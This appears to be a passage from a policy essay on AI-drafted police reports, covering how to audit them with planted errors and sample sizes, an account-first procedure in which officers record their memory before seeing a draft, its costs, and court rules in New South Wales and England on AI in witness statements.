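An auditor can test review better by planting errors, because the auditor then knows how many there are to find. The Federation of American Scientists suggests planting the kinds of mistake that AI is likely to make, unlike Axon's sentences about trained squirrels. Its memo describes a 2025 project at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers corrected prepared reports containing inventions, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no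 training in editing AI text and knew the result had no consequences, so they may do better at work.

Planting a false mention of a knife in a real report would be dangerous if the officer missed it. The software would have to block the report until someone removed the error, as Axon's does with its planted mentions of squirrels. It should also record whether the officer found the error before first trying to submit, because a blocked officer knows something is wrong.

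### How many reports to check

Suppose a department wants to know what share of its signed reports contain at least one serious error. If it expects about 2 percent and wants an estimate within one percentage point, the usual formula for the number of reports is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected error rate, e is the margin and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.02 and e = 0.01, this comes to about 750 reports. Halving the margin to half a percentage point would take four times as many, or about 3,000.

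If comparing a report with its recording takes 45 minutes, checking 750 reports would take about 560 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work. A small department that drafts 500 reports a year would still have to check about 300 of them to estimate that year's error rate with the same precision.

If a large department checks a random sample of 300 reports and finds no errors, it has good evidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent, but it hasn't shown that the software is safe. A sample of that size would contain no errors only about 5 percent of the time if the true rate were 1 percent, but 22 percent of the time if it were 0.5 percent. A department that drafts 20,000 reports a year at an error rate of just under 1 percent would sign nearly 200 faulty ones.

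The 1 percent limit also assumes that the checkers find every error in the reports they examine. If they find only half, the limit rises to about 2 percent. If only 15 of the 300 reports involved someone speaking a language other than English, finding no errors in those 15 would leave open an error rate of up to 18 percent for such cases. The auditor should therefore sample extra reports from the groups where mistakes are most likely or most harmful, and should choose them at random rather than let officers submit their best work.

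### Who should run the tests

Axon has the product, the drafts and the engineers to run an audit, but it also has an interest in good results. Its product card describes Draft One as "rigorously evaluated", but an outsider can't check that without the data. A police department has the recordings but would be judging its own officers, and prosecutors might have to tell defendants about any errors it found.

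A Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm, lead the testing. The institute would fund universities to develop test methods and consult the federal standards agency, NIST. Its own staff would then test each new product and major update and send the results to every American law enforcement agency. The memo compares this with NIST's existing tests of facial recognition software. It also proposes research on how departments can keep checking quality after they buy a product, and annual summaries for Congress and the public.

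Central testing makes sense because few departments could do it alone. According to the memo, even the New York Police Department has little reason to pay for research that mostly benefits thousands of other agencies. The Carnegie Mellon project suggests that the testing would be worthwhile. Its researchers produced police reports with three kinds of AI and found that error rates varied by product and by type of report. In one assault case, the input showed that nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility but included no reason, and the AI wrote that the victim had refused to go. A department choosing software would want to know which products make such mistakes and in which cases.

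A harder problem is that there is no agreed correct report to compare a draft with. Two careful officers may write different but acceptable accounts of the same arrest, so it is difficult to give a whole report a single score. A tester can still score particular facts. In a staged incident, for example, the researchers know whether the actor pulled an arm away. For facts the recording doesn't settle, the paired test doesn't require knowing what happened, because it compares two drafts with each other.

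Police and vendors shouldn't be the only ones to decide which facts matter. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026), 15 British police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics judged the risk of 13 uses of AI. Of the five groups that considered software that transcribes or translates calls, statements and interviews, one rated it low risk, three medium risk and one unacceptable. The participants came largely through a network working on racial bias in policing, so they don't represent the public. But they kept asking whether a tool works and who benefits, which are sensible questions for an audit too. According to the paper, British guidance tells forces to evaluate such tools but doesn't explain how, and forces rarely do so or publish the results.

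Secrecy is a more direct obstacle. Anyone can test a general model that is open to the public, as Guey and colleagues (2026) did with eleven language models in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. Testing a police product requires an account from the vendor or a department, and the vendor can change the underlying model or its instructions without telling the testers. The test recordings would also need to stay secret, or a company could tune its software to them. Departments have some leverage, since they could refuse to buy a product unless the contract lets independent researchers test it, publish their findings and repeat the test after each major update.

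## Design rules that keep the officer's account separate

Even software that passes every outside test will show officers a finished story before they have told their own. A department can avoid this by having officers record what they remember before they see a draft or any footage. The software then writes its draft from the camera recording, without receiving the officer's account. A lawyer can later compare the two, which will be independent except for whatever the officer said on camera.

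### Seven rules and their side effects

The rules in this table are based on how drafts and memories go wrong. Each rule reduces one danger but has a drawback, and some make a different danger worse.

| Rule | Danger it reduces | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| The officer records a time-stamped account before seeing a draft or footage | Memory contamination | An officer can settle on a favourable story early |
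| The model never receives that account | Conformity to the author | The draft lacks whatever the microphone missed |
| Every sentence links to its moment in the recording | Inventions, and careless checking | A link can make a doubtful sentence look proven |
| The record separates what the officer observed, heard and inferred | Beliefs that read as facts | False precision, if the officer isn't sure which it was |
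| The software lists conflicts and doesn't resolve them | Narrative smoothing | Trivial differences can bury important ones |
| Doubts appear word for word | Lost hedges | A misheard phrase looks like an exact quotation |
| No drafting for use of force or serious crime | Errors where they can do most harm | Officers may enter a lesser offence to get a draft |

Keeping the officer's account away from the model is difficult because an officer who follows Axon's advice and describes everything aloud puts much of that account into the recording. Removing those remarks would destroy evidence, but the software can attribute them, writing "the officer said that he pulled away" instead of "he pulled away". The model would also have to work without the details an officer types in beforehand and any report field that names the offence. A department could make an exception for a list of names, addresses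 and number plates, because speech recognition often gets these wrong and correcting them rarely favours anyone's account.

A separate program can list conflicts between the account and the draft without breaking the same rule. It needs both documents to find differences, but it runs only after the system has locked them, and it can't change either. It may miss a conflict or describe one too mildly, so the lawyers still need the originals.

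A link shows where a sentence came from, but the sentence may still be false. "He resisted" could link to the moment when the officer shouted "stop resisting", and a busy reader might take the link as confirmation. Links can also mislead an officer who replays an unclear passage after reading the transcript, because he or she expects to hear the same words. When the speech recognition software marks a passage as uncertain, the system could hide the text until the officer has listened and typed what he or she hears.

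Criminal Legal News' *AI-Generated Police Reports Must Have Guardrails* gives an example of why a report should record what an officer saw, heard and inferred separately. If an officer shouts "the suspect has a gun!", the report might state that the officer saw a weapon or only that the officer shouted those words. The audio supports only the second version. A colleague who heard the shout could truthfully write "I heard that he had a gun" and "I believed he had a gun", but not "I saw a gun". Only that colleague knows which sentences are true, and is more likely to know before reading a draft than afterwards. Officers must also be able to answer "I don't know", or they will feel pushed to guess.

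The ban on drafting for serious cases protects people who could face long sentences, but not those charged with minor offences. Stanley notes that in minor cases the report is often the only account apart from the defendant's, so flawed drafts could increase the number of injustices. In serious cases the report is usually one source among many, though its errors can do more damage. Boulder's police chief told the COPS Office that the department began with minor incidents. But according to Stanley, an Axon executive said in 2024 that prosecutors and police agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions", and that most agencies then using Draft One used it for all incidents.

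A case can also become serious after the software has drafted the report. A man who seemed unhurt when officers handcuffed him may go to hospital the next day and file a complaint. If officers always record their own account before the software drafts a report, the department will already have one.

### One roadside stop, step by step

The invented roadside stop from earlier, in which a man's hand moved near his waistband as a bus went past, shows how the rules would work together. Suppose that the officer also found a bag of pills on the pavement. An account-first procedure might go like this:

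1. The stop ends at 22:20. The evidence system won't let the officer play the footage or request a draft yet.
2. At 22:35 the officer sits alone in the car and speaks into a phone for four minutes. The app asks for everything the officer remembers, then asks open questions about what the officer saw, heard and thought, and how good the view was.
3. The system stores the audio of this account with the time and locks it. The officer can correct the app's transcription in a separate note.
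4. The drafting software transcribes the camera recording. Without receiving the account, it produces a list of statements in time order, each with a speaker and a link.
5. A separate program compares the two and lists the differences.
6. The officer plays the linked passages and adds a dated comment to each difference, but can't change the original account.
7. The officer signs a statement that the account is what he or she remembered at 22:35, and that the comments are what he or she believes now.

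The comparison might contain these entries:

| Point | Officer's account at 22:35 | Camera recording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand | "It went toward his waistband. I didn't see it go in." | Officer: "toward his waistband, I think". Colleague: "Into it?" Officer: "Yeah, hang on." | Possible conflict |
| The view | "Poor. It was dark, and I was watching his face." | Officer: "I could really see" (audio unclear) | Conflict |
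| Question about weapons | Asked before the handcuffs went on | Asked 20 seconds after the handcuffs clicked | Conflict |
| The man's explanation | Doesn't remember one | "I was pulling my shirt down" | Only in the recording |
| The man's behaviour | Kept looking at a parked van | Nothing | Only in the account |

Both columns have the hand moving "toward his waistband", but both remarks are the officer's, so this is one witness saying much the same thing twice. The entry about the view is more useful because the officer had called the view poor before reading the transcript, and so has a reason to doubt the transcript's "I could really see" and replay the passage carefully. On the question about weapons, the officer might comment, "I can hear that I asked afterwards. I remembered it the other way round."

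The prosecutor and the defence lawyer would receive the same file: the camera recording, the account as audio and text, the list of statements, the comparison with the officer's comments, and the log. The prosecutor would notice that the only support for "into his waistband" is a distracted reply to a leading question. That weakens a charge of possessing the pills, so the prosecutor might have the bag tested for fingerprints before deciding whether to charge the man with it. The prosecutor could also check the video for his glances at the van, which the audio can't confirm.

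The defence lawyer would learn that the man had explained the movement at the scene, that the officer hadn't seen the hand go in, and that the officer had misremembered the order of events. All three could help challenge the search. From an ordinary AI-drafted report, both lawyers might have learned only that the man "reached into his waistband" and said he was adjusting his shirt.

The procedure wouldn't remove every influence on the officer's memory. By 22:35 the officer had found the pills and answered the colleague's question, and either could have changed how the officer remembered the hand. The procedure also wouldn't by itself get the file to the defence before a guilty plea. That would need a separate disclosure rule.

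The software in this example never writes a narrative. It must give a speaker and a link for each statement, quote doubts word for word and leave conflicts unresolved, so its output is closer to an annotated index of the recording. A department that still wanted a narrative could have the officer write one, or use the officer's account itself.

### What the procedure would cost

The procedure would use up much of the time the software is meant to save. Kulkarni and colleagues report that officers who use Draft One told Axon it saves 21.93 minutes per report, or about 42 percent of the usual writing time. If recording an account took four minutes and going through the differences took ten, about eight minutes of that saving would be left. But if the saving were only 2 percent, as in the Manchester trial, the officer would lose about 13 minutes per report, or most of an hour on a shift with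 four reports.

These estimates are rough. They may overstate the time needed, because the officer would have no narrative to edit, or understate it, because a long incident could produce dozens of differences. Experience in medicine also suggests modest time savings at best. Doctors who chose to use AI note-taking software saved about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments, according to a summary by the criminologist Ian Adams that the ACLU quotes.

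A simpler design would drop the draft and keep only the spoken account. According to ASIS International, an association for security professionals, the police department in Fort Collins, Colorado, let officers dictate their reports to transcription software before it adopted Draft One. A member of the department recalled that each new method had saved a little time but perhaps hadn't reduced officers' frustration. Dictation is therefore practical, but it didn't satisfy this department.

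An early account can also be dishonest. An officer who has used too much force can use those four minutes in the car to build a defence, and the time stamp will then make a tailored story look spontaneous. Recording the account before the officer watches the footage still makes lying riskier, because the officer has to guess what the camera caught. As Stanley notes, an officer who watches the footage first can find out whether the camera missed something illegal and lie about it safely.

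Honest officers may respond to the same risk by saying as little as possible. A statement like "I observed furtive movements and detained the subject" is hard to contradict, but it records almost nothing of what the officer remembered. Open questions about the hand, the light and the officer's position would make such an answer look evasive. Supervisors could also send back accounts that contain only stock phrases, if they ask for more detail before the officer sees the footage.

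Prosecutors may worry most about the extra inconsistencies. The comparison of the roadside stop gives the defence at least three questions to ask about one short encounter, and defence lawyers could raise the same mistakes when the officer testifies in later cases.

The wording of the signature could prevent some of this harm. If an officer wrongly remembers that the question about weapons came before the handcuffs, certifying that order of events would be false, but certifying that the officer remembered it that way at 22:35 would be true. An officer could even truthfully sign California's stricter statement for a file with conflicting entries, but only if each entry is worded as a memory or as the content of the recording.

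The mismatches between an officer's memory and the video would exist even if the officer never recorded a first account, but nobody would find out where they were. Whether exposing them is a drawback depends on whose case it is. It helps a defendant who never reached into his waistband when the officer remembers that he did.

### Prohibition, signatures or transcripts

The ACLU says police should not use AI to draft reports at all. It considers some of the problems, including the contamination of memory, "not even theoretically solvable". That is nearly right about the products companies now sell. An officer can't responsibly sign a draft without reading it, and reading it can change what the officer remembers. Warnings, error searches and footage reduce this effect but don't reliably remove it.

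The account-first procedure doesn't fully protect the officer's memory either, because the officer eventually reads the comparison and may testify a year later from a memory that has absorbed some of it. But the procedure preserves what the officer remembered beforehand, evidence that a court would otherwise lose. A department could go further by having officers sign only their own accounts and paying someone who wasn't at the scene to check the software's text against the recording, so that the arresting officer never reads that text. This would solve the problem in theory, but it would take another person's time, and the software was bought to save time.

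Stanley also raises objections that changing the order of work wouldn't address. Axon doesn't publish the instructions it gives the language model. Stanley imagines that such instructions could tell the model to write the narrative so that the officer doesn't appear to violate the Constitution. There is no evidence that any company does this, but a defendant can't rule it out. Stanley adds that these companies sell to only one side of an adversarial system, which gives them a reason to design products that favour that side. Both objections support publishing the instructions and testing the product independently, but they support a ban only if companies refuse.

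The ACLU's 2026 post adds a practical argument that even a small risk to defendants is too much if the software brings no benefit. It quotes Adams's conclusion that no independent evaluation supports vendors' claims to police departments about speed and quality. Unlike the claim about memory, this argument depends on evidence that could change, because a later product might save a good deal of time.

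Axon argues that its existing safeguards already deal with careless review. Kulkarni and colleagues write that the INSERT placeholders give officers "ample opportunity and incentive" to read the draft and edit it further. Police Magazine reported that, when Axon launched the product, the company said it had calibrated the model to prevent speculation and embellishment, and that another round of human review follows the officer's signature. Axon could fairly add that American courts have always relied on an officer's signature, and that officers who find the official tool too slow may turn to ChatGPT.

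But placeholders can't protect the officer's memory, because the officer fills them in after reading the sentences around them. By the time officers reach "INSERT: describe the suspect's hand movement", they have read a story in which such a movement leads to a search. The stronger safeguards also depend on departments wanting them. According to Stanley, Axon's chief executive said most agencies "wouldn't use" the planted errors.

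A middle position would allow software to transcribe but not to write. In *It’s Not A Police Report, It’s A Transcription*, Lukens proposes calling the machine's output a "scene transcription", because a report requires an officer's observation and judgement. Officers would add their own observations and say where information came from when necessary. They would record routine tasks, such as canvassing a neighbourhood or calibrating a radar, with check boxes, so that they don't risk perjury over a stock sentence in a narrative. Lukens would delay AI-written reports until the technology is more transparent and the courts and the public widely accept it.

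This would prevent much of the smoothing and keep the software from writing in the first person. It would also suit the many incidents that need little narrative, such as a speeding violation, which Lukens suggests a transcript could easily document.

However, Lukens describes transcription as simple and objective, which overstates how well speech recognition software works beside a busy road. A transcript that wrongly attributes a colleague's "Into it?" to the officer can contaminate the officer's memory, just as a narrative can. Check boxes have a similar weakness, since an officer can tick "radar calibrated" out of habit. Officers should therefore record their own accounts before reading even a transcript. With that addition, the middle position is very close to the procedure for the roadside stop.

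### Court rules on AI in witness statements

Some courts outside the United States already forbid witnesses to have AI draft their accounts, as Draft One does for officers. The Supreme Court of New South Wales, Australia, has applied its practice note on generative AI, SC Gen 23, since 3 February 2025. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopted it from the same day. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extended it from 12 January 2026 to that court, which hears most of the state's criminal cases. Neilson's *‘Not a substitute’* (2024) reported that lawyers who break the rules risk contempt of court and the loss of the evidence.

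The state's Land and Environment Court has a parallel note, the NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025). It bars anyone from using generative AI to produce the content of a witness statement, or to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. Every statement must disclose that generative AI was not used in these ways. The ban exempts transcription, spelling and grammar correction, and work that only prepares for drafting. Lawyers may still use AI to summarise transcripts or to draft the prosecution's outline of its case.

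Under these rules, a Draft One narrative would presumably be unacceptable as an officer's witness statement, though the rules don't seem to cover an internal report that nobody offers in evidence. Stanley's alternative, in which software transcribes an officer's spoken account and lightly cleans it up, would be borderline, because cleanup can go from correcting grammar, as in "he done it," to rephrasing, such as changing "his hand sort of went down there" to "he reached toward his waistband."

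England's Practice Direction 57AC covers witness statements for trials in the Business and Property Courts, which deal with commercial disputes. It aims to keep statements in the witness's own words, and under its guidance lawyers should avoid leading questions. A lawyer may draft the statement, but its content must not go beyond the record or notes of what the witness said. The practice direction does not expressly ban AI. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, cites the leading commentary on the civil rules in its consultation paper *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). That commentary concludes that the rules seem to prevent generative AI from suggesting any substantive content.

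The council proposed that trial statements prepared with lawyers' help include a declaration that AI had not generated the content, including by rephrasing it. It also noted that unless the rules require lawyers to keep the notes or audio of the interview, a statement prepared with AI could mislead and nobody could check it. In a police file, a locked copy of the officer's first account would make that check possible.

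The Civil Justice Council's final report, published in October 2026, changed the test. It recommended that witnesses of fact, who testify about what happened rather than as experts, declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), the council's working group was concerned with the result of using AI rather than the use itself or the tool. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules has yet to act on the proposal, one of 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

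An officer who reads a machine's draft, deletes it and writes a fresh report could truthfully declare that AI had not generated the report, but couldn't safely declare that AI had not influenced it. A declaration about influence therefore covers memory contamination, but witnesses often can't know whether a draft has influenced them. The court could check the declaration against an account the officer gave before seeing the draft.

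The English Court of Appeal has already relied on an account recorded before a witness used AI. A judge in Lewes had halted a rape trial after learning that the only prosecution witness had used AI to prepare for cross-examination. The witness's phone contained a summary of the events, likely questions and suggested answers. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2026 and ordered a new trial date, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026). Police had recorded an interview soon after the witness first complained, long before the witness used AI, so AI could have affected only the answers in cross-examination. The jury could also see the AI documents, because they were still on the phone.

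The judges nevertheless said that all witnesses should be firmly discouraged from preparing with AI, and suggested that police chiefs, prosecutors and the criminal rules committee consider regulating the practice. The case involved a witness who rehearsed with AI, which differs from an officer signing a report that AI drafted. But the prosecution was saved by a recording from before the AI was involved and a copy of what the AI wrote, and an account-first procedure would keep the same two kinds of record.

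### Who already requires the officer's account first

No police department appears to have published a policy that requires officers to record their own account before they read an AI draft. Departments that require such an account before officers watch footage of a shooting could extend the rule to drafts and transcripts by adding a few words, but the rule would also have to cover routine incidents, where officers use the software most.

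The Federation of American Scientists writes that drafting from body camera recordings leaves no opportunity to record the officer's experience first. Current products work this way, but the technology doesn't require it. Axon's Draft One already lets officers dictate details before it writes anything. To keep the officer's account separate, Axon would have to store that dictation with a time stamp, keep it out of the model's input and make officers complete it before they could open a draft or the footage.

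Truleo's Field Notes is the closest product on sale, because it asks the officer for details. The company's chief executive told the COPS Office that after a domestic call, for example, it asks about any injuries and any children, including their names and birth dates. The officer must then review the report, fill in what is missing and sign it. Answering questions makes the officer recall the event early, which probably helps memory. But the model also writes the report from those answers, so it has the officer's version to follow. Unless the department keeps the original answers, nobody can compare them with the software's draft.

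Careful questions may also help people judge how well they remember. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants who wrote with the guided version of GPT-4 tended to feel clearer about the event when they remembered more of it (a correlation of 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match). Among participants who used ordinary GPT-4, those who felt clearer tended to rate its output as more accurate (0.66). The groups were so small that this contrast could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it would favour software that asks questions before it writes, since courts want to know how sure an officer was.

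Prosecutors could introduce an account-first rule without waiting for a legislature or a vendor. Under this rule, an office would accept an AI-assisted narrative only if it came with the officer's own recorded account, timestamped before the draft. Fair and Just Prosecution already urges district attorneys to weigh the risks of these tools when they set their own policies, and King County's prosecutors have refused AI-assisted narratives altogether.
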